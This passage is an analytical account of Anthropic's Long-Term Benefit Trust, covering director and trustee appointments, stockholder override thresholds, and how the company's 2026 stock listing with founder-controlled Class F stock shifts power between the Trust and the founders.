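| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 of 6 |

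The Trust appointed its first director about eight months late, and Stein-Perlman could find no explanation. It gained the right to elect most of the board in November 2024 but did not do so for about 17 months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment and noted that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

The count of four depends on whether the Trust chose Liddell, because Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust. Kingston at first inferred that it had, but later decided that Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, whose seat may have passed to the Trust in November 2024. Liddell seems more likely, because if Amodei had counted, the Trust would have had three of the five directors as soon as Hastings joined, and Anthropic would have had no reason to call the majority new in April 2026. The pseudonymous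 writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, also puts Liddell among the Trust's directors after reading the latest certificate, and lists Amodei in a seat that common stockholders fill.

On either count, the majority lasted 38 days. Kreps's departure left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' choice. The certificate gives the chief executive a second vote to break ties, so the stockholders' side would have won if the two groups had split. Under the March 2025 version, he could not cast that extra vote where he had a conflict of interest, such as on his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway.

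Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October 2026, when loops described the board. The Trust still had the right to fill it, and neither the stockholders nor the certificate prevented it from doing so. A search for a good director can take months, but by then the Trust had been entitled to a majority for nearly two years and had held one for less than six weeks.

### The trustees

The Trust also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. Its first five trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became the Trust's chair.

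Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. They were the two trustees with the strongest backgrounds in AI risk, and the Trust had replaced neither by mid-2024. It therefore elected its first director with three members, none of whom specialized in AI.

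The next recruits came mostly from public life. One was Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that Bahl's and Robinson's terms ended at the same time. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became the fourth member in July 2026, beside Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and that the company intended to add a fifth.

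Cuéllar had left by October. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that Anthropic named Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, on October 21. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying an account in Fortune, said he filled one of two vacancies. That leaves four trustees and one empty seat. Based on public records of appointments and departures, the Trust has not had all five trustees since December 2023.

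Kingston, who counted only three trustees before Stubbs joined, wondered whether investors had used their supermajority to shrink the Trust. The later reference to two vacancies suggests they had not. He also thought the trustees were well placed to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less well placed to consider whether people could lose control of advanced AI. He noted, though, that Bernanke had endorsed *If Everyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

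In October, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This seems a fair description of the trustees' careers, though Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense, and has written about how AI models' varying answers make research hard to reproduce. Anthropic defends its choices by arguing that AI will affect security, health and democratic institutions as well as technology, so the Trust needs people who understand those fields. But the 2023 argument for having a Trust rested on catastrophic risk, and judging whether a company has tested for that properly takes technical knowledge. The trustees could hire experts or use their information rights to request this knowledge from the company, but whether they do so is not public.

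When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the trustees also advised the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially about the risks and social effects of AI. Under an earlier version of the company's safety policy, a senior employee reported to the board and the Trust every quarter on whether the company was following it. Advice and reports can matter a great deal, but the company can ignore them, so the Trust's independence depends on its right to elect directors.

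### Three ways to amend the arrangement

The founders wanted to prevent end runs around the Trust, and they also expected to have made mistakes. Morley and colleagues describe three procedures for making a material change to the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This procedure was available only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
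- A supermajority of stockholders approves it. The trustees' consent is not necessary.

The procedure that let trustees and directors amend the arrangement by agreement had to expire once the Trust could elect most of the board. Otherwise, the Trust could have chosen most of the directors, and they and the trustees could have rewritten the arrangement without asking stockholders. The procedure ended in November 2024, when the Trust gained the power to elect a majority, although it had elected only one director by then.

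Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes. It called the stockholder supermajority a "failsafe" and explained that few designs of this kind come out right the first time. Morley and colleagues wrote that the supermajority guards against the trustees' own actions and "safeguards the interests of stockholders".

The failsafe has a reasonable purpose. Trustees choose their own successors, so without it no voter outside the Trust could remove them if they became careless or took up a cause that had little to do with the company. But it also lets stockholders remove trustees who are doing what the founders wanted, in the situation they built the Trust for. The Trust's protection therefore depends on how many stockholders must agree, and which ones.

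### The thresholds

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave numbers for the required stockholder vote in 2023, but the numbers were in the certificate of incorporation, which anyone could order from Delaware. The required vote is called the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders can reach it either through a class-by-class vote, in which three groups must each approve, or through a single vote of all the stock that votes on general matters.

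| Who votes | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Class-by-class vote (all three groups must approve)** | | |
| Voting common stock that the founders hold | Majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | At least 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| **Or a single vote of all general voting stock** | At least 75% | At least 85% |

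The higher supermajority thresholds took effect in November 2025. The certificate raises the thresholds only once, on "the one-year anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date", and the phase-in finished in November 2024. Anthropic had written that the required supermajorities "increase as the Trust's power phases in", which suggests that they rose in step with the Trust's share of the board, or at least that they had risen by the time the phase-in finished. AI Lab Watch called this description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate, but allowed that it might refer to the unpublished agreement that governs the Trust.

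The lower thresholds still applied to Anthropic when OpenAI's recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. They rose in November because of the money Anthropic had raised, not in response to OpenAI. The terms of the increase were in Anthropic's certificate by mid-2024 at the latest.

Both kinds of vote exclude the Trust's own Class T stock and all non-voting preferred stock. Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel told a reporter in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count toward any supermajority. He added that holders of Series B stock, much of which the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, also had no votes. Some of Anthropic's largest financial backers therefore could neither override the Trust nor help protect it, and the power lay with a smaller group whose membership is mostly unknown.

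Employees' voting common stock counts in the single vote but not in the class-by-class vote, where the only common stock that counts is the founders'. A separate contract, the Voting Agreement, defines who is a founder. Series A holders, by contrast, can veto any class-by-class vote even if their stock is a small part of the company. Theirs is the only threshold that did not rise, and it fell slightly, from a majority to exactly half. The Series A investors included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded AI safety work, so people sympathetic to the Trust may have held part of this veto. But the veto stays with the stock, and buyers of Series A shares may not share that sympathy.

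Changing the Trust's provisions in the certificate also requires approval from at least 75% of the board. On a full board of five, that is four directors, including at least two elected by the Trust if it had filled its three seats. On a board of seven, it is six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. The trustees can remove directors they have elected, so they could replace anyone who seemed ready to approve a change they opposed.

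The slow appointments weakened this protection. From May 2024 until Hastings arrived, the board had four members, one of whom, Kreps, was elected by the Trust. The other three made up exactly 75% of the board. Unless empty seats count in the total, they could have approved a change to the certificate over Kreps's objection if the stockholders also agreed. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seats they were entitled to.

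### A worked example

Suppose that Anthropic's general voting stock carried 100 votes, leaving out the stock that does not count. This split is invented, because the real one was not public:

- Founders: 32 votes
- Staff with voting common stock: 18 votes
- Series A investors: 12 votes
- Later investors with voting preferred stock: 38 votes

The table shows which coalitions could have met the stockholder threshold. Unless a row gives a fraction, everyone in a group votes the same way.

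| Coalition | Votes in favor | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half of the founders, Series A and later investors, counted by stock in each group | Just over 41 | Yes, class by class | No |
| 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A, 75% of later investors' stock | 58.5 | No (exactly half of Series A is not a majority) | Yes, class by class |
| Founders, staff and Series A | 62 | No | No |
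| Staff, Series A and later investors | 68 | No | No |
| Founders and later investors | 70 | No | No |
| Founders, Series A and later investors | 82 | Yes, either way | Yes, class by class only |
| Founders, staff and later investors | 88 | Yes, single vote | Yes, single vote |

The rule in force until November 2025 was weaker than "75%" suggests. Holders of about 41 votes in 100 could have met it if they belonged to the right groups, and all 18 staff votes could have been cast against a change without blocking it. The later rule is stricter except on Series A, but 58.5 votes can be enough in this split. Three larger coalitions fail because each lacks a group that must approve: the one with 62 votes has no later investors, the one with 68 has no founders, and the one with 70 has no Series A holders.

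In this example, the founders can block any change if they vote together. If seven founders held equal amounts of stock, any two of them could defeat a class-by-class vote under the later rule, because the other five would hold only about 71% of the founders' stock. But those two would hold only about nine votes, so a single vote could still pass with 85 of the remaining 91. If investors held enough of the voting stock to leave the founders with less than 15%, a single vote could pass even if all the founders opposed it.

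### The case that the Trust might be powerless

Stein-Perlman made his argument in May 2024, before he had seen the certificate. Anthropic regularly cited the Trust as evidence that it could put safety ahead of profit, yet by its own account stockholders could overrule the Trust, and the company had not disclosed how many would have to agree. He argued that this power would matter even if nobody used it, because trustees who knew that stockholders could abolish their role might avoid provoking them. Publishing a percentage would be easy, so Anthropic's reluctance suggested to him that the terms would look bad. He accepted that other people might properly have a check on the Trust, but objected to the secrecy.

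The weakest step is the inference from silence, because companies routinely keep their agreements with investors private, whatever the terms. When he obtained the certificate a few weeks later, the numbers turned out to be respectable, at least from November 2025, and he found no major problem elsewhere in it. He concluded that "absence of badness is a small positive update," but added that he had no background in corporate law and would probably have missed a well-hidden loophole.

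He changed his mind on some points. At first he thought Anthropic could weaken the Trust by amending the article on the board's composition, which the special protection does not cover. He then found a clause on Class T stock that seems to prevent this. After trying, without much success, to work out who held which shares, he came to think the stockholder thresholds were probably reasonable. He also became much less worried about enforcement after someone he had consulted told him the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules, though he had not verified this.

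The largest remaining question was what the Trust Agreement, the contract under which the trustees act, contained. Anthropic had not published it. Stein-Perlman expected most of the stockholders' real power over the Trust to come from this agreement, particularly from provisions on enforcement. He asked Anthropic to publish it or, failing that, to let an outsider read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. He also asked the company to promise to announce major changes to the Trust. In October 2026, more than two years later, loops could still find no public copy of the agreement.

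Anthropic responded to some of these concerns. Israel said that Amazon and Google had no voting shares, which answered the fear that they could vote to end the Trust. Anthropic also began listing its directors and trustees on a permanent web page, with the reasons for Matheny's and Christiano's departures, so that outsiders could follow changes. Morley and colleagues had already written that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the related contracts all use the same amendment procedures, which would mean that the Trust Agreement is no easier to amend than the certificate. That is reassuring if it is right, and the people who drafted the documents should know, but outsiders cannot check it. It also doesn't settle whether the certificate's 75% board requirement applies when stockholders amend the Trust Agreement. If it doesn't, the directors' protection of the Trust would cover only the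 certificate.

### What the private agreements could do

Two readers of the certificate disagree about whether it lets stockholders override the Trust. Stein-Perlman read the 2024 version as allowing an override if the stockholders meet the threshold and 75% of the board agrees. He noticed another clause that seemed to forbid any weakening of the Trust while Class T stock exists, but set that reading aside as too strange to be right. loops read the version Anthropic filed in September 2026 and found no provision that lets other stockholders override the Trust. The only way loops found to convert Class T stock into ordinary common stock requires a supermajority of several classes of stock and the Trust's consent.

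The two documents may differ, or one of the readers may be mistaken. The clauses might also be compatible, if the certificate uses the same stockholder threshold both for converting the stock with the Trust's consent and for amending the article that protects it. The readers' disagreement about the certificate matters less than their shared conclusion about the Trust Agreement. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust over the trustees' objections must be in that agreement, which is the document Stein-Perlman had worried about most.

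Between 2023 and March 2025 Anthropic added a clause to the certificate about certain decisions listed in another private contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement. These decisions could require the approval of either the investors' director or at least 61% of the directors in office. Three directors out of five make 60%, and four out of seven make 57%, so even with a full set of directors, the Trust's side could not have taken these decisions without winning over Razavi or another director from outside the Trust. The list is not public. If it included dismissing the chief executive, which people usually consider a board majority's most important power, the Trust's majority would not have been enough to do it. loops found that the clause was gone from the latest certificate, but thought it likely that the unpublished agreement still gave the investors' director some special powers.

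The company can enforce the Trust Agreement, and so can groups of stockholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough, though the required size and period are undisclosed. Morley and colleagues present this as accountability, and it would help if the trustees failed to do their work. But the only parties known to be able to sue are the company that the Trust oversees and the investors whose influence it was designed to offset. A stockholder could not sue just because the trustees had cost it money, but it could argue that they had neglected the financial interests that the Trust's purpose requires them to weigh.

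The company could in theory sue trustees for neglecting safety, but it would have to accuse them of supervising it too gently, which seems unlikely while the same managers are in charge. Nobody represents the public in enforcing the trust, because the statute that Anthropic's lawyers relied on covers noncharitable trusts. Delaware's attorney general therefore lacks the authority that office used to win conditions from OpenAI.

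Some criticism of the Trust concerns informal pressure rather than its legal documents. In November 2023, two months after Anthropic announced the Trust, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its undisputed legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, then took him back within days after staff and investors revolted. Anthropic's staff and investors could put the same kind of pressure on directors elected by the Trust. Even investors without votes had influence, because Anthropic needed to keep raising money. In a message about seeking investment from Gulf states, Dario Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of future rounds can give investors some soft power, but he thought the company could resist by refusing conditions. The Trust is not known to have played a part in any such refusal, and no public dispute between the trustees and the company's leaders has yet tested whether its legal powers would hold.

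## What did Anthropic's 2026 stock-market listing change about the Trust?

After the listing, the Trust can still choose most of Anthropic's directors, but one of those choices now needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The seven co-founders gained control of nearly everything else that stockholders decide. Outside investors lost influence, and their old power to help override the Trust seems to have passed to Anthropic's employees.

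On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. By late September it was asking its shareholders to approve founder control. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the plan followed a founder-control structure at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) became public on 26 October. The company amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for retail investors. Anthropic priced the shares on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day.

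### Five classes of stock

The new charter separates voting rights from economic rights, meaning claims on the company's profits and value. Only two of the five classes of stock have economic rights, and only one of those two normally has voting rights.

| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers, founders, employees, earlier investors | General matters, one vote a share, with 49.9% of the total for the whole class | Yes | No end date |
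| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | None | After fewer than three founders remain |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of Class T directors | None | No end date |
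| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None | When Class F ends |

Anthropic's Class N stock lets a partner invest without having a say in how the company is run, unlike OpenAI's stock of the same name, which lets the Foundation appoint directors.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of Anthropic. Anthropic has therefore set aside tens of billions of dollars for public benefit, but the stake gives the fund no influence over how the company behaves. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has both a large stake and the right to choose directors.

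Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder with about 3.2% of Class A after the offering, which comes to 1.6% of the total vote. Those two figures imply that there are about 7.4 billion Class A shares, so a general vote would divide roughly like this:

| Holder | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|
| Founder LLC's Class F share | 50.1% |
| The founders' own Class A shares | 11.2% |
| Buyers in the November offering | 6.6% |
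| Employees, earlier investors and other Class A holders | 32.1% |

People who bought shares in the offering paid $81 billion for less than 7% of the votes. Even if every Class A holder outside the founding group supported a resolution, it would get under 39% of the vote. Issuing more Class A stock changes how the 49.9% is divided among Class A holders but does not change the founders' 50.1%, because the Class F share gains enough votes to keep the proportion.

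### How the seven founders cast one share

Founder LLC is a limited liability company with seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that Benjamin Mann is not a member. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

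Each member has one vote on how Founder LLC casts its share, whatever the size of their own holding. A majority decides, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote. Dario Amodei can't direct it alone, unlike Musk, who personally holds most of SpaceX's votes. Some decisions inside Founder LLC need a higher threshold, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus that does not list those decisions. The founders can vote their own Class A shares however they like.

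If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the votes cast by Class A holders, subject to a quorum. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three on a resolution. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favor, 60% of the Class F votes are too, and the resolution gets 60% overall. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the other stockholders, which gives the founders a reason to settle their differences in private.

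The arrangement can also concentrate power over time. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote, Lichtenberg reported. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and they could do so without losing their say. The Class F share lasts as long as three founders remain, and two of those three would be a majority. In principle, two people with small stakes could decide every general stockholder vote at a company worth more than $1 trillion.

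The share starts to expire if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that a 450-day period then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, about a year and a half after the process started. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

### The seven board seats

According to Anthropic's registration statement, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board seats. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains the exception to this authority.

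| Seats | Who chooses | Who can remove | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| Three | General stockholders, among whom Founder LLC has 50.1% | General stockholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |
| One | The Trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent | The Trust, with the committee's consent | Probably the seat that Jay Kreps left empty in May |

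Holders of voting preferred stock had separately elected Razavi to represent them. None of the new classes of stock gives investors their own seat, so the founders can now decide who fills all three general seats. Anthropic's investors had negotiated for a director in 2023, when the Trust received its stock, and gave up this protection at the listing.

The Trust also gave up some of its freedom to choose directors. In the charter that Anthropic filed in September, loops found four seats for directors elected by the Trust and did not mention any committee's consent. If that description was complete, the trustees could have filled Kreps's seat with anyone they liked until the listing, but either chose not to or could not find anyone in time. After the listing, they need the founders' cooperation.

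La Nación reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A Delaware corporation's board usually appoints its own committees, so the Trust's directors might try to change the membership. But they would need four of the seven votes and can be sure of only three. Unless the charter provides another way to appoint the committee, the founders' influence over the seventh seat helps them keep influence over the committee.

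Anthropic's president, a founder, can sit on the committee that can reject the Trust's nominee because Anthropic is a controlled company, as SpaceX is. Nasdaq exempts such companies from the rule that directors who choose nominees must be independent. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects a majority of its board, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* noted in relaying a CNBC report.

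### Whether the Trust's majority would hold in a dispute

Suppose the Trust's three directors want to delay a model they think is dangerous, while the three directors the founders chose want to release it. The seventh director decides. If that director votes for release, the Trust loses four to three, and it cannot replace the director without the committee's agreement.

If the seventh seat were empty, the vote would tie. The September charter let the chief executive break ties, and Dario Amodei would presumably vote for the release if his side wanted it. If the new charter dropped that rule, the motion to delay would fail for lack of a majority, and management could go ahead unless the release needed the board's approval. In both cases, a dispute over the seventh seat helps the founders more than the Trust, because managers can keep running the company while the seat is empty.

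Only the Trust can nominate someone for the seat, though, so the founders and the trustees have to agree on the person. That person may well be an independent director with a reputation to protect, who might side with the Trust on the extreme questions it was created to handle.

The seventh director could also matter in a sale of the company. Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger before stockholders vote on it. Founder LLC could supply a stockholder majority by itself, but the founders' three directors need a fourth vote to send a merger to stockholders. The Trust's three directors and the seventh could together block it.

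These limits leave the Trust with much less control than the word "majority" implies. It fully controls three seats and shares control of a fourth, which is enough to prevent the founders from running the board alone but not to control it over their opposition. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told La Nación that trustees who disagree with directors have to go through the effort of removing them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

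Even a secure board majority would not let the trustees run the company. Anthropic states in its registration statement that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concluded that the Trust can exercise power only through its choice of directors. Its three directors would need the seventh director's vote to remove him as chief executive against the founders' wishes. He could still keep his board seat, since stockholders elect him to it.

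Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Their backgrounds are in drug making and corporate finance, so the committee has the same gap in technical expertise as the Trust. The committee is part of the company's board, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation that oversees the company.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

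Before the listing, stockholders could override the trustees if enough founders, Series A investors and later investors agreed, or if holders of 85% of the general voting stock did. The new charter has five classes of stock, none of them for Series A or later investors, so Anthropic had to drop or rewrite the first rule. The replacement matters more to the Trust's independence than any other term of the listing. Libnanews reports that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment, but its report does not list them.

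Zvi, who read the registration statement closely, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. Two other reports support this reading. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections, and The Information reported in September that employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Those ties would most likely be between the Trust and the founders. Class E also ends when Class F does, which would make sense if Anthropic designed the two classes to act together.

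Ordinary corporate law would make it hard to overrule the Trust by amending the charter. Section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The Trust holds all of Class T, so it could veto such a change. Any way around the trustees would already have to be in the charter or the Trust Agreement, for example as a vote that converts the Class T share or transfers it to somebody else. This agrees with what loops inferred from the September charter. KSL reports that the charter covers the possibility of the stock reaching a holder not bound by the company's mission, so Anthropic appears to have planned for a transfer.

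Zvi's wording rules out an ordinary majority vote, because the founders could win one without the employees' help. They already have about 61.3% of the general vote through Founder LLC and their own Class A shares. The rule must therefore set a higher threshold or give employees a separate vote. The table shows what the founders would need if the rule required a supermajority in a single vote.

| Threshold | Founders' votes | Votes still needed | Share of all other votes |
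|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 61.3% | None | None |
| 75% | 61.3% | 13.7% | 35% |
| 85% | 61.3% | 23.7% | 61% |

At an 85% threshold, the founders would need the votes of about 3.5 billion more Class A shares. Only about 4.7 billion remain outside the founders' holdings and the shares sold in the offering, and earlier investors own many of them, so employees probably could not supply the votes alone. At 75%, the founders would need about 2 billion more, which is more plausible but still difficult. If founders and employees can succeed without outside investors, a separate Class E vote seems the more likely mechanism.

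According to Zvi, Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If, hypothetically, 200 early employees had each pledged 2 million shares and the other 5,100 had pledged an average of 20,000 each, the early employees would have 400 million of the 502 million votes in a separate vote.

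If the rule required majorities of both Founder LLC and Class E, four founders and 126 of the 200 early employees could end the Trust's rights, even if the other three founders, the other 74 early employees, all 5,100 later employees and every trustee were opposed. They would have 252 million Class E votes against 250 million. A 75% requirement would take 189 of the early employees, or fewer of them with substantial support from newer staff.

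The weighting by pledges has a reasonable purpose. Employees who have promised their shares to charity stand to gain less personally from a higher share price, so they may protect the mission better than staff who plan to sell. But many have worked for the founders for years, and they still have careers at Anthropic. In a dispute between the trustees and the founders, most would know the founders personally and few would know the trustees.

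Anthropic may also have kept its old requirement that 75% of the board approve any change to the Trust's provisions in the certificate. On a full board, at least two of the three directors the Trust elects freely would then have to agree. If this rule survives and covers the override, Zvi's claim is much weaker than it sounds. If not, the Trust keeps its powers as long as the founders and enough employees want it to.

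In either case, the danger to the Trust has changed. Its critics feared in 2024 that investors would combine to remove a body that stood in the way of profit. Public investors now have little prospect of doing that by themselves, so the Trust is better protected against them, but it has much less protection against the founders it oversees.

### After the founders leave, or without Class T stock

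The charter sets out what happens if one or both of the special shares cease to exist. Who would then control the company depends on which share goes first.

| Special shares remaining | Who elects most directors | Who elects the rest | Who decides general matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class T | The Trust, with consent needed for one seat | Founder LLC | Founder LLC |
| Class T only | The Trust | Class A holders | Class A holders |
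| Class F only | Founder LLC, presumably | Founder LLC, presumably | Founder LLC |
| Neither | Class A holders | Class A holders | Class A holders |

If most of the founders leave, the Trust will become the most powerful body in the company, and Zvi expects it to run Anthropic. It will deal with public stockholders instead of a founder bloc, and they will elect only a minority of the directors. The Class E shares will also have expired, so employees will no longer be able to help overrule the Trust.

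KSL reports that once Class F is gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. On a board of seven, the groups would have three, two and two members, with one group up for election each year. Companies once widely used staggered boards like this to deter hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since gone back to electing every director annually. Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

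Staggered terms would matter most if the Trust no longer elected any directors. A buyer of most of the Class A stock would then need two annual meetings to win four of the seven seats, which would give the existing directors time to negotiate or find another buyer. As long as the Trust elected the majority, such a buyer could not win control of the board.

Losing the founders and keeping the Trust would arguably bring Anthropic closer to the 2023 design than it is now. Anyone who values independent oversight should worry more about Class T disappearing while Class F remains, because the founders could then presumably choose all seven directors. This would happen if founders and employees used the power that Zvi describes.

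Anthropic would remain a public benefit corporation in any of these cases. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow what the company calls "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose." Anthropic says it included such arrangements to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." The directors would still have the ordinary duty under Delaware PBC law to balance the public benefit against other interests, without putting it first.

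The listing made that duty somewhat easier to enforce, because stockholders of a listed PBC can sue with only $2 million worth of stock, or about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83. Stockholders of a private PBC need 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $22 billion at that price, since Anthropic has about 13.2 billion shares outstanding. A modest fund can now bring a case if it thinks the company has neglected its public purpose, or if it thinks the directors have neglected returns for the sake of safety.

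### The case for founder control

Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic before the offering, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Selling stock to pay for computing power had heavily diluted the founders' stakes. Without the Class F share, the seven founders together would have about 22% of the general vote, and other stockholders could replace the three directors the Trust does not elect.

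Anthropic told investors that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which saw it in September. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020, and none has left Anthropic. The plan also spreads power among the seven, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Musk. Their promise to give away most of their equity reduces, but does not remove, their personal interest in the share price.

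Some financial evidence also supports founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. Returns to stockholders also don't show whether a company kept a promise to the public.

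Gadinis gave La Nación a clearer example of what the public benefit form can do. Even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to own a public forum, refusing him would have breached their duties to stockholders, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a PBC could legally have turned him down. Anthropic's directors could also rely on a founder bloc that no bidder could outvote.

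Anthropic warned that, under founder control, buyers of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" before stockholders. The interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other holders, and their votes do not depend on their economic stake. The structure could also discourage a takeover that other holders would welcome. Anthropic added that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even if that reduces near-term stockholder value.

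### Objections to the structure

Stockholders may want more safety than founders do, the reverse of what these warnings assume. The Straits Times points to Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise Meta's child-safety policies at its annual meetings, but the company resisted, and Zuckerberg's super-voting stock meant they could not win a vote he opposed. If Anthropic's founders became less careful than its investors, a stockholder resolution asking for more safety testing would fail in the same way. The Trust was supposed to provide a check in that case, so its loss of full control over the fourth seat matters.

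Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that the legal structure settles much before a conflict arises. She told La Nación that the test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." She expects the pressure to come from competitors, especially Chinese developers whose open models may answer requests that Anthropic's refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI might then reconsider their restrictions.

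Her other objection is about who defines the benefit. Revenue is easy to measure, but a company can describe almost any successful AI product as good for humanity. People in Silicon Valley who sincerely believe that may not ask the right questions, and the founders have worked together for years. The trustees come from public health, foreign policy, economics and physics and are at least outside that circle, but their nominee for the seventh seat must satisfy the founders.

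Zvi's criticism focuses more on how Anthropic presented itself to investors. He thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down how much it would pay for safety, apparently because it wanted to sound like a normal business. It also told investors that it would slow frontier model development only as part of an industry-wide effort. In his reading, the business plan depends on AI systems that help build their successors, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals without them. If he is right, the founders' 50.1% protects their freedom to slow down, but they have told investors not to expect them to do so alone.

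Gadinis was more hopeful about disclosure. A listed company must publish its finances and answer questions from a large investing public, and he thinks the wish to keep investors' trust could be as powerful as any other mechanism in the structure. The registration statement already disclosed more about the board and the founders' voting arrangements than Anthropic had volunteered in five years. But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, not every decision where safety and revenue conflicted.

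### Since the listing

The first trade on 19 November was at $111.50, 34% above the offering price. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and its seven founders sold the rest, about $280 million worth each. The founders kept nearly all their stock and must hold most of it for up to a year. Anthropic's finance chief sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at average prices of about $90 and $92, above the offering price but well below the first trade, according to *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a disclosure that company insiders must file.

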